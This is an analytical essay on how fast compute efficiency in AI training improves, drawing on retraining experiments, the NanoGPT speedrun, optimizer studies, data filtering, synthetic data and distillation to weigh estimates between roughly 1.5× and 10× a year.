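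Post-training can bias the estimates in either direction. The 2024 study measured only pretraining, so it missed improvements such as reasoning, which Epoch AI puts at roughly a tenfold gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks. The later studies use scores that include some of these improvements, but their compute figures mostly cover pretraining alone. They therefore understate the compute behind a model whose score depends on a lot of reinforcement learning, which matters more as developers put more compute into post-training. The figures also leave out the compute used for a teacher model when a smaller model is trained on its outputs.

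### Catching up and moving ahead

The high and low estimates differ partly because they measure different kinds of progress. Scher measured catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Frontier progress is how much the best possible model improves when compute stays the same. Catch-up should be faster for several reasons.

The first developer to reach a given level of capability often uses more compute than necessary. Suppose it uses 10²⁶ operations, and six months later a rival with better methods matches its model with a quarter of that. The trend line then shows a fourfold drop in compute in half a year, or 16× a year, even if neither company has learned anything in the meantime. Followers also know that the goal is achievable, may know roughly how the leader did it, and can train on the leader's outputs. A company trying to build something better than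 every existing model has none of these advantages.

Which rate matters depends on the purpose. A government that wants to know when a small, unmonitored computing cluster could train a dangerous model should look at the catch-up rate, regardless of whether the saving came from invention or imitation. Someone who wants to know how good the best models will be in two years needs the frontier rate.

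Frontier progress is harder to measure because it depends on what older methods would have achieved with budgets they never had. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* comes closest to an estimate. The best models gained about 0.55 capability units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, and the paper estimates that better methods and data alone would have added about 0.3. By that calculation, a little over half of the improvement would have happened without any growth in training compute. The same uncertainty in k gives the 0.3 estimate a range of 0.1 to 0.5.

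### An insider's guess

People inside AI companies know their own compute figures, so their estimates should be better than outsiders'. In January 2025, Dario Amodei guessed that efficiency gains were worth about 4× a year. His team had published an estimate of 1.68× a year in 2020, and he said that progress had probably sped up since.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, doubts that all of this is progress in methods. Amodei's guess of 4× a year would compound to more than 16,000× over the about seven years he had worked on Transformers. Byrnes thinks the guess implies at least 3,000× even if the pace was slower at first. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the corrected balance of model size and data, total perhaps 10×.

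His explanation is that Amodei may be counting some gains twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilization drops to 40% until its engineers bring it back to 60%. The engineers may well call this a 1.5-fold gain, but anyone who counted the new chips at 60% utilization has already included it. Similarly, engineers may adapt the training program to use shorter number formats that a new chip supports, and an outsider would see that gain in the price of computation.

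Amodei's wording partly supports this reading. He listed new hardware among the things that shift the curve, and said the older 1.68× figure left out hardware and efficiency. The error would matter a lot in a forecast. *From AGI to ASI* multiplies better chips (1.5× a year), higher investment (2.5×) and better algorithms (3×) to get about 11× annual growth in effective compute, which it rounds down to 10×. Replacing the 3× with Amodei's 4× would give 15×. If his figure already includes the 1.5× from chips, this counts chips twice, and the correct result is 10×.

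Byrnes also tried to break down the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 that Karpathy reported. His rough split is 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from making better use of the hardware, and 8× from better data. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations needed, together by 40× in seven years, or about 1.7× a year. The rate could be higher for larger models, because GPT-2 was small and some methods help large models much more.

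Byrnes says he has no experience training language models and remains confused about what Amodei meant. The 4× may also include data improvements, which count as efficiency gains under the definition used here. Still, removing a hardware gain of 1.3× to 1.5× a year would leave about 3×, so the insider's guess is not good evidence for a rate well above the 2024 baseline.

### A best guess, and whether it will last

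After reviewing this literature in early 2026, Anson Ho settled on an estimate of 10× a year for efficiency gains across all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. In his newsletter for Epoch AI, he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his guess might change from day to day. His main reason for believing in rapid progress is that different approaches all find improvements of several times a year. But these approaches are less independent than that suggests, because Scher, the *Rosetta Stone* paper and Whitfill and colleagues all use Epoch AI's compute estimates, and the last two rely on the Llama 3.1 family. A rate of several times a year looks well supported. Choosing 10× over 4× depends much more on judgement, and on how much of the recent gain from reasoning one includes.

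These studies give little sign that progress was slowing. When Ho and colleagues allowed the rate of progress to change at the start of a given year, they found faster progress afterwards for every year they tried, though the difference was usually small. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that capability at the frontier grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. However, the same test wrongly detected a speed-up 38% of the time in simulated data that had none. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from April 2026, found a speed-up in three of four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models. But faster growth in capability may come from more compute as well as from better methods.

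Whether the gains can continue depends on what produces them, which a trend line can't show. Whitfill and colleagues assume that developers find better methods mainly by running experiments, so the pace of progress depends on how fast their compute for experiments grows. If that growth halved, progress in methods would eventually halve too. Their model predicts that, if compute spending follows OpenAI's projections, AI will reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks seven years later than a simple extrapolation would suggest.

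The historical data fit this theory, but they also fit one in which compute for experiments doesn't matter, because compute and capability both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, with no period in which research continued without growth in compute. Whitfill therefore recommends experiments in which researchers choose the compute and the method.

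## Experiments that retrain old and new methods

For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran small experiments at MIT to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the statistical trend implies for 2012 to 2023. They trained language models on the same text with methods from the 2010s and with modern ones, and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same loss.

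### Replacing one part at a time

The researchers took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component with an alternative, and retrained the model. If the altered model needed 1.4 times as much compute to reach the target loss, they counted the original component as a 1.4× gain in compute efficiency.

| Newer component | Older alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers in the network before each layer | Rescaling them after each layer | 1.87× |
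| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the parameters | Plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Newer schedule for the size of training steps | Older schedules | Under 1.05× |

Multiplying such gains overstates what they achieve together. Moving from an LSTM, the type of network that the Transformer replaced, to the modern Transformer reduced compute by 7.9×, not the 21.7× expected from multiplying the separate gains. Four changes to the Transformer since 2017 should have saved 3.55× by the same calculation but saved only 1.33×, or 2.7× when comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves. This is probably because the parts of a model suit each other. An old part may do worse in a modern model than it did in the model people designed around it, so removing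 modern parts one at a time makes each look more valuable than it was.

Some inventions are hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers: about 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Even with these, the total gain is only about 76×, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### An advantage that grows with compute

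An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries information forward in a memory of fixed size. A Transformer can access every earlier token directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both in a range of sizes, up to 20 or 30 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a better loss of 4.4.

The gap widens because the two scaling curves have different slopes. Gundlach and colleagues subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model can remove, and found that the rest shrank with training compute C roughly as follows:

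Transformer: C^−0.093

LSTM: C^−0.067

To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in its compute. At 2017 budgets, the advantage was around 77×. Later changes to the Transformer had little effect on its scaling exponent, which was 0.089 with 2017-style components. Over five orders of magnitude of compute, the difference between 0.089 and 0.093 adds less than a factor of two.

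The second gain that grew with compute came from correcting the balance between model size and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended that parameters grow as C^0.73 and training text as C^0.27, where C is training compute. With 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly the budget of a notable model in 2023, their rule gives a model with 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. The later Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter gives 10 billion parameters and 210 billion tokens.

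Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for how much compute the Kaplan rule wastes. It gives almost no waste at 10¹⁹ operations, a factor of 1.8 at 10²¹, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 7.3 at 10²³. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that nobody corrected the rule until 2022 partly because the mistake wasted little compute at earlier budgets and finding it took many large training runs. The formula shows how much compute a developer would have wasted by following the rule, but for many models nobody outside the company knows whether the developer followed it.

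Extending both results to the budgets of 2023 gives this account:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² operations |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with the Kaplan rule | 352× |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7× |
| Mixture of experts and the smaller changes | 2.6× |
| Total | About 3,360× |

Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms. On that scale, the first two rows account for 88% of the total. All the gains together amount to 2.1× a year. Their product is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000×, but it excludes better data and tokenizers, which could account for most of the difference.

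Commentators often quote different totals from earlier versions of the paper. Gundlach and colleagues' 2026 ICML abstract gave 6,930× for the same years. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* quotes 21,400×, and MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the paper, attributed 91% of the gain to the two large changes. The last two figures are for the larger budgets of 2025, so they would be higher in any version. But the ICML figure covers the same period as the current one and is twice as large, which suggests that these totals are not very firm.

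### How one invention can look like yearly progress

Suppose researchers invent a new design in year 0 and nothing afterwards. The new design is four times as efficient as the old one at 10²⁰ operations, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Compute budgets grow tenfold every two years.

| Year | Training budget | Efficiency relative to the old design | Efficiency relative to the new design |
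|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁰ | 4× | 1× |
| 2 | 10²¹ | 8× | 1× |
| 4 | 10²² | 16× | 1× |
| 6 | 10²³ | 32× | 1× |

The measured rate of improvement in methods depends on which design each year's best model is compared with. It is 41% a year against the old design and zero against the new one, and both measurements are correct. If the budget had stayed at 10²⁰, the comparison with the old design would have shown a gain of 4× in year 0 and no further change.

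Gundlach and colleagues show the same thing with their own curves. They take a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers and assume that this design is a constant 2× more efficient than an ordinary Transformer. Efficiency then grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't grow relative to ordinary Transformers. A rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little unless the baseline method and the amount of compute are also given.

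It is less clear how far this explains the statistical estimate of about 3× a year. A commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that the data include models with different amounts of compute at different dates, so the fit should show no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute. That is right in principle, but compute rose over time, and the fitted equation has no term for a gain that changes with scale, so some of the effect of scale may well be counted as progress over time.

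However, scale dependence can't explain everything. GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b are both Transformers, so the switch from LSTMs doesn't account for the gap between them, or for the rapid catch-up among models released since 2023.

### Five orders of magnitude

The largest LSTM in these experiments took roughly 10¹⁷ operations to train. The results are extrapolated to budgets about 100,000 times larger, so a small error in a slope can produce a large error in the estimate. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger while holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed. The estimated total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in every case, so the finding about where the gains came from is more robust than the figure of 3,360×.

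The slopes could be wrong because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and very few have tried to scale LSTMs well. With better settings at every size, the LSTM's curve might be steeper. The extrapolation may therefore be too high. At 10¹⁹ operations, the fitted curves put the Transformer's advantage above 100×, while Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate of 20× to 50× by Sanderson and colleagues at about that scale. But the experiments could also understate the Transformer's advantage, because the models processed only 128 tokens at a time and Transformers probably gain more than LSTMs from longer passages.

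Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts that scale dependence is important, but warns against relying on one paper and calls for similar experiments with more compute. That seems right, since the experiments give good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale but weak evidence of how large that advantage is in a modern training run.

### Races to a fixed target

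Public competitions are a different kind of experiment, with a complete record of what people changed. In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants try to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Every run uses the same text.

Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the speedrun's time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds), a 31-fold speedup. METR (2026) classified the records by where the ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a 6.7× speedup, adaptations of existing work 3.0×, and ideas invented for the speedrun 1.6×. A later entry cut the time to 77 seconds (Wang, 2026).

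A 31-fold gain in 22 months is 6.5× a year, but that rate is a poor measure of how fast the field advanced. The starting program reproduced a 2019 model, and most of the first 20 records applied methods that other developers already used. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* therefore spreads the gain over the years since GPT-2 and gets about 1.6× a year at fixed data and model size. Nearly all of the gain came from using fewer operations. Better use of the chips contributed only about 1.1×, because the starting program already ran efficiently.

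METR reports that Whitfill also found a rate of 1.6× to 1.7× a year. On the same chips, Whitfill estimates a total speedup of 707× since 2019, which includes gains from shorter number formats and faster software. Gundlach's comparable estimate is around 75×, though it is for cost rather than speed. Whitfill and Gundlach agree about operations but disagree about how inefficiently people ran them in 2019.

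The rate of 1.6× also matches an earlier version of the Origin paper, which implied 1.58× a year for models trained with about 10¹⁸ operations. Gundlach calls the match suspiciously close, and it is partly luck. For 2019 to 2023, the years both studies cover, the paper predicts a total gain of 2.85×, while the speedrun implies 6.77×. Some speedrun tricks may work only at that size or for that target, and others may be real improvements that the paper did not capture.

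In nanochat, where Karpathy beat GPT-2 for about $73, the target is a score instead of a loss, and participants can also choose the data. Byrnes attributes 40× of the 600-fold saving to the learning algorithm and the data, and counting operations gives a rough check on that figure. The $73 run took about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Karpathy believes OpenAI trained GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens. That would have taken 9 × 10²⁰ operations, or 21 times as many. Epoch AI assumes about twice as many tokens in its database, which makes the ratio 44. Byrnes's 40× is between these two ratios, which amount to 1.5× and 1.7× a year.

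The 2.5× gain that Byrnes credits to better use of the hardware can't keep growing, since utilization can't exceed 100%. A commenter on Byrnes's essay collected published utilization figures for large training programs, which ranged from 30% in 2019 to 55% in 2024. After the $73 run, nanochat contributors in one week cut the training time from 3.04 hours to 2.76, partly by switching to faster 8-bit operations.

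Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, made this comparison more systematically. They retrained published model recipes from 2019 to 2025 on public datasets from the same years, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer recipes reduced the compute needed for a given score by 3.7× over the six years, or 1.24× a year, and newer data reduced it by 12×. Changing both at once reduced it by about 15×, or 1.57× a year. Here too, multiplying the separate gains overstates the combined gain, since it would give 44×.

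Patel and Han caution that many of the better recipes not only saved compute but also made larger training runs possible, for example by keeping parameter updates from growing out of control. Experiments that compare recipes on a small model don't measure this benefit.

### Do gains from small models survive at scale?

A developer who finds a 1.4× gain on a small model needs to know whether the gain will hold in a run that costs thousands of times as much. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested this for optimizers, the rules that adjust a model's parameters during training. AdamW has been the standard optimizer. Its main rival is Muon, which came out of the NanoGPT speedrun and treats each matrix of parameters as a unit instead of adjusting every number separately.

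*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives, including some that their inventors had described as twice as fast. It found that many of the claimed gains came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. In one popular setup, changing only the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, made AdamW up to twice as fast. With every optimizer carefully tuned, the best alternatives were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion.

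Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found that these optimizers kept a steady advantage of about 1.4× from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, provided that the settings changed with model size in the right way. With the wrong rule, the advantage quickly vanished. They suspect that most of the disagreement over whether the gain disappears with scale comes from poor settings for the larger models, where careful tuning takes too much compute. They also estimate that a 2% change in loss can change the calculated compute by 40%.

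*Muon* (2025) reported even better results, with Muon needing about half of AdamW's compute at every model size tested. But the paper reused AdamW's settings for Muon, so it is unclear how the two would compare if each were tuned separately. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) tested a refinement of Muon and found that comparisons without proper tuning overstated the refinement's benefit about tenfold. The small benefit that remained grew with model size, but the largest model tested used only 15 million parameters per token.

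A small test can miss the benefit of an architecture change that a larger test detects. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) studied Canon layers, small additions to a Transformer that mix information between neighbouring tokens. An earlier experiment had found no benefit on real text. The new tests used better data, at least ten times as many training tokens, and models of up to 8 billion parameters, and every matched comparison favoured Canon layers. At 1.3 billion parameters, a model with Canon layers trained on 1 trillion tokens beat an ordinary one trained on 2 trillion, so the layers at least halved the data needed for equal performance. The design hadn't changed, but the earlier experiment was too insensitive to detect its benefit.

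Developers have since used Muon to train much larger models, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, so at least one group judged it worthwhile at that size. Public experiments are far smaller. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/200 of what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. For most methods, only the companies that train the largest models can know whether the gains persist at that scale.

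### If training budgets stopped growing

According to the Origin paper's curves, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from about 77× at 2017 training budgets to about 1,300× at 2023 budgets. Larger budgets produced this further 17× gain, or 1.6× a year, which includes the benefit of the Chinchilla correction to the balance of model size and data. If budgets had stayed at their 2017 level, developers would have kept the 77× advantage but had no use for the Chinchilla correction, and perhaps no reason to discover it.

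The experiments with small models suggest that if budgets were fixed, progress in pretraining, including data, would continue at perhaps 1.5× a year, compared with the usual estimate of about 3×. Even 1.5× may be too high, because the people who set these records relied heavily on research that growing budgets had paid for.

Fixed budgets would also make good ideas harder to find. A method that helps only large models looks useless in a small test, as Canon layers did. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, says that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Developers who lack the compute for a large test can't tell which small-scale results would hold at large scale. Whitfill and colleagues describe a separate problem, which is that developers with less compute run fewer experiments.

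The slowdown may be milder for several reasons. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction may not be the last inventions whose gains grow with compute. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture of experts as a constant 2× gain, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute, reaching 7× at 10²² operations in one and 20× at 10²⁰ in the other. Developers who stopped increasing compute at a high budget would still have such methods to discover. Forethought adds that there may be more undiscovered methods at large budgets than at small ones, in which case extrapolating from the past could overestimate or underestimate future progress. Epoch AI also noted in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

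AI systems can also do more of the searching. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two coding agents that worked for two weeks on a version of the race in which only the optimizer and related settings may change. They needed 2,930 training steps, 2% fewer than the best human result of 2,990, after about 10,000 runs and around 14,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H200 chips. This shows that agents can improve on a heavily optimized program. Such a search is practical because each run is tiny, and it would be far harder for a method whose benefit appears only in large models.

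Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations. Its drafters worry that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year. If much of that fall depends on ever larger runs, the cap would stay effective for longer than they assume. But this argument is mainly about pretraining loss. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably also works better at scale, though it says there is no conclusive evidence. A developer could also stay below the cap and still improve its data or train on a stronger model's outputs.

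Scale-dependent gains also help cheap models less than the best ones. A developer who holds capability fixed uses less compute each year, and these gains shrink as compute falls. At 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate the total gain from algorithms over about a decade at perhaps 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would give for hardware over ten years. If small models have improved much faster than that, most of the improvement must come from their training data.

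## Better data, synthetic data and distillation

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better training data.

Millidge's main example compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. The two have practically the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen3 performs so much better that matching it with Llama 2's kind of data would take orders of magnitude more compute. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages. Qwen3 was also trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble what benchmarks test. Millidge compares them to two children of equal aptitude, one of whom has prepared for the exam since birth. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts, but benchmarks don't include them.

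Millidge offered this as an opinion from experience, and proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han effectively ran that experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, and the results supported Millidge's view. Newer data reduced the compute needed by 12×, or about 1.5× a year, while newer recipes reduced it by 3.7×.

The 2019 dataset, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset, UltraFineWeb, is far larger and much more carefully filtered. But The Pile, a collection from 22 sources that is also newer than OpenWebText, did much worse than it, probably because patents, legal opinions and parliamentary proceedings were little help on ten benchmarks of fairly easy questions in English. The savings might be quite different on a test of law or programming.

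### Choosing better web text

Training on a token takes the same number of operations whether or not the model learns anything from it. If half the tokens in a dataset are spam and duplicates that don't improve the model, removing them halves the compute needed for the same result.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives unusually full figures for how much text a developer throws away. Reflection, an AI company, started with 245 billion web pages and removed exact duplicates. It handled most text in other languages separately. The rest shrank like this:

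| Stage | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| Web text without exact duplicates | 111 trillion |
| After removing near-duplicates | 52.7 trillion |
| After rule-based filters | 19.5 trillion |
| After filters that use trained quality classifiers | 9.7 trillion |

Reflection measured the effect of a better filter by training models of increasing size, changing only the data, and calculating how much compute it would have taken to reach the new loss with the old data. Ranking English web pages with its own quality classifier instead of a widely used public one made training 1.35 times as efficient. Repeating the best pages up to about twice, instead of sampling all the retained pages equally, saved roughly another 10% of compute.

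*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* also compared selected text with unfiltered text, using over 500 models. Its method selects web documents that resemble benchmarks' practice questions. Models trained on these documents matched the scores of models trained on unfiltered text with about a fifth of the compute (a 4.7× gain), and those of models trained on a strong existing selection with about half (2.1×).

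Some of this gain comes from specialisation, since models aimed at ten particular benchmarks lost some of their broader abilities. But models aimed at 39 other benchmarks still matched or beat models trained on the existing data selection when tested on the original ten, so the method does more than prepare a model for the benchmarks it targets.

Large models benefit from looser filters. In the same study, it was best to keep the top 3% of text at 10²⁰ operations and the top 30% at 10²³. Reflection divided its English web text into twenty quality tiers and found that the best number to keep rose from three in its smallest tests to six in its largest. Patel and Han suggest that small models have little capacity to waste on mediocre text, while a strict filter leaves a large model with too little training text. Their 12-fold gain from data came from small models, so the gain may be smaller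 for the models that companies sell.

### Text written by experts and by models

Web pages rarely show how a doctor reaches a diagnosis or how a programmer finds a bug. Developers therefore pay experts to write questions, answers and step-by-step reasoning, and to build practice environments for reinforcement learning, such as copies of popular websites. A model can learn from a demonstration a skill that it would otherwise have to piece together from a lot of ordinary text.

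Millidge put the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply expert data, at around $1 billion each in 2025. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes reasons that companies wouldn't spend billions a year on this data if it didn't improve their best models, so it must also reduce the compute needed for a given score. That seems right, but Byrnes doesn't estimate the size of the effect, and Patel and Han didn't test it. Expert data also replaces compute with human work, which a count of operations leaves out.

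Synthetic text is text that a model writes for another model to learn from. One common method is to rephrase web pages, for example as questions and answers. *Physics of Language Models* describes why this can help. In earlier experiments from the same project, a model often couldn't answer a question about a fact it had read 100 times in exactly the same words, but it could after reading the fact in varied wordings.

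The same paper reports runs in which Nvidia trained 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each and changed only the dataset. The average score on ten tests was 60.1 with Nemotron-CC, which includes rewritten pages, and 57.0 and 53.2 with two other filtered collections of web text. The datasets also differ in how their makers filtered them, so rewriting may account for only part of the gap.

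### Getting more from a limited stock

Strict filtering leaves developers short of good text. Reflection had only 13.7 trillion unique tokens but trained Beam on 23.8 trillion, so it repeated some of the data. On average, code was used 2.3 times and scientific text 2.1 times.

Repetition also makes it harder to choose the right mixture of sources. If a developer tests a mixture on a sixteenth of the planned tokens and goes through the best source once, the full run would go through that source 16 times with the same mixture. The test therefore makes the source look more valuable than it is. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) corrected for this by repeating data as often in the small run as in the full run. On a Wikipedia test, one such small run came within 0.10 of the optimum for a model with 1.17 billion parameters, compared with an error of 0.85 without the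 correction.

A developer who runs out of good text can repeat it or paraphrase it. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, compared the two by adding a term to the usual loss formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

Here D is the number of fresh tokens and D′ the number of repeated or paraphrased ones. The factor η is the value of an extra token compared with a fresh one. It starts near 1 and falls as D′ grows, so the total benefit levels off. Qin and colleagues fitted this formula to models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. For models with 20 fresh tokens per parameter, their fitted values imply roughly these limits:

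| Parameters | Most that repetition can add | Most that paraphrasing can add |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 14 times the fresh text | 35 times |
| 600 million | 4 times | 0.7 times |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 1.5 times | 0.03 times |

I doubt the last row, which implies that paraphrasing is almost useless for models of a practical size. Nvidia's best dataset includes rewritten text, and its model had 8 billion parameters and 125 tokens per parameter. The formula gives paraphrasing even less value under those conditions. Qin and colleagues also cite studies in which rephrased text made pretraining about three times as fast, or five to ten times as fast when it made up around 30% of the mixture. They used a small model to write their own paraphrases, in only a few styles. The finding that extra copies lose value with scale seems more reliable than the exact limits.

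These comparisons leave out the compute used to write the paraphrases. By the formulas for serving and training compute, the 1.7-billion-parameter model that wrote them needs about 3.4 billion operations per token. Training a 600-million-parameter model on that token takes 3.6 billion, so including the writing would nearly double the compute per paraphrased token. For a 30-million-parameter model, writing a token takes 19 times as much compute as training on it. The writing compute per model falls if a developer reuses the text to train many models.

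Ordinary pretraining also doesn't extract everything from the text it uses. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) let models look up passages from their pretraining data while answering questions. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the lookups helped as much as multiplying pretraining compute by 4.9 on average, but by only 2.9 for the largest model. They also add work to every answer, so a model that needs less training compute because of them can be more expensive to run.

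### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation is the most direct way to turn one model's ability into training data for another, called the student. In ordinary pretraining, the student learns only from the token that came next in a text. A teacher model can also supply the probability it gave to every alternative, which shows which other words would have made sense. A developer without access to these probabilities can train on the teacher's written answers. Either way, the training data is cleaner and more informative than most web pages, so the student needs less of it.

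A well-known early example is DistilBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT. According to Anson Ho's newsletter for Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. Judging by its size, running it took perhaps 1.7 times less compute than running BERT, while the square-root rule would predict almost six times less from a 33-fold saving in training. Distillation can therefore save much more compute in training than in running the model.

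The 33-fold figure also ignores the teacher. If training BERT took 100 units of compute, the accounts look like this:

| What the count includes | Compute per student | Apparent gain over training BERT |
|---|---|---|
| The student only | 3 | 33× |
| The teacher and one student | 103 | None |
| The teacher, shared among ten students | 13 | 7.7× |

Which row is right depends on the question. A company that already has the teacher, and sells it to customers anyway, needs only 3 more units of compute to make the next model. A newcomer that trains on a rival's outputs also needs little compute, because the rival has already trained the teacher. But the world needs all 103 units to reach this level for the first time. Databases of training compute usually list only the student's 3 units, so a trend line through their figures shows a large efficiency gain even if no method of training from scratch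 has improved.

Running the teacher also takes compute. A teacher with ten times as many active parameters as its student needs about 20 operations per student parameter to produce a token, while the student needs six to train on it. If only one student trains on each token, leaving out the teacher's operations understates the compute used to train that student by a factor of more than four.

Distillation doesn't by itself create a higher level of capability, because even a perfect imitation would only match the teacher, mistakes included. Developers can partly get around this limit. Reflection trained specialised versions of Beam and used distillation to merge their skills into one model, which may be better overall than any of its teachers. A developer can also let a model reason for a long time and then train it to reach the same answers with less reasoning. In both cases, the extra ability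 comes from other training or from compute used for reasoning, and distillation passes it on.

If no stronger models appeared, distillation could still make the existing level of capability cheaper for a while, until the student models became too small to hold what the teacher model learned. For now, developers are still producing plenty of stronger models to distill from. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's pretrained models on a fixed sample of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

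Byrnes proposes that distillation is the main reason the compute needed to run a model of fixed quality has fallen, by one estimate, about threefold a year. As the largest models improve, so do the small models distilled from them, which then pass levels that used to require a bigger model.

This is plausible, but distillation can't explain a continuing decline on its own. If it always let a student match a teacher ten times its size, it would cut the running cost tenfold, but only once. Next year's students will be cheaper at the same level only if the teachers, the distillation method or something else has improved. If Byrnes is right, much of the yearly fall in running costs depends on progress in the strongest models.

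### Do the numbers add up?

Anson Ho agrees with Millidge that better data probably explains much of the measured progress, and considers synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of the argument. But Ho isn't convinced that they explain all of it. At Ho's estimate of 10× a year, efficiency would have grown a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3.

The measured gains fall far short of that. In Patel and Han's experiment, the newest recipe and data together saved 15×. Multiplying this by DistilBERT's 33× gives about 500×, or 2.8× a year over six years. The calculation assumes that the two gains don't overlap, which favours a higher figure, but it leaves out expert data, reasoning and any gains that appear only in large models. A rate of around 3× a year is therefore easy to believe, but most of a 10× rate remains unexplained.

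Ho also notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates progress at 6× a year without distilled models and 5× a year with them. These results count against the view that distillation drives the trend, though researchers can exclude only the distillation they know about.

Targeted data also doesn't explain the 2024 baseline of about 3× a year well, because practising exam questions shouldn't help a model much with predicting Wikipedia articles. It better explains the faster rates that researchers find on benchmarks. Ho and colleagues did find that most of the gain in their 2024 data seemed to come from models needing less text rather than fewer parameters, which fits Millidge's view. But small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result, so Ho gives it little weight.

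### How soon others match the best models

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, show how long a new level of capability stays exclusive to closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on an index by Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

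The 93 days include the 29 days since Moonshot published the weights. Matching Fable 5.1 therefore took 64 days, compared with 95 for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1. These figures start from public releases, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

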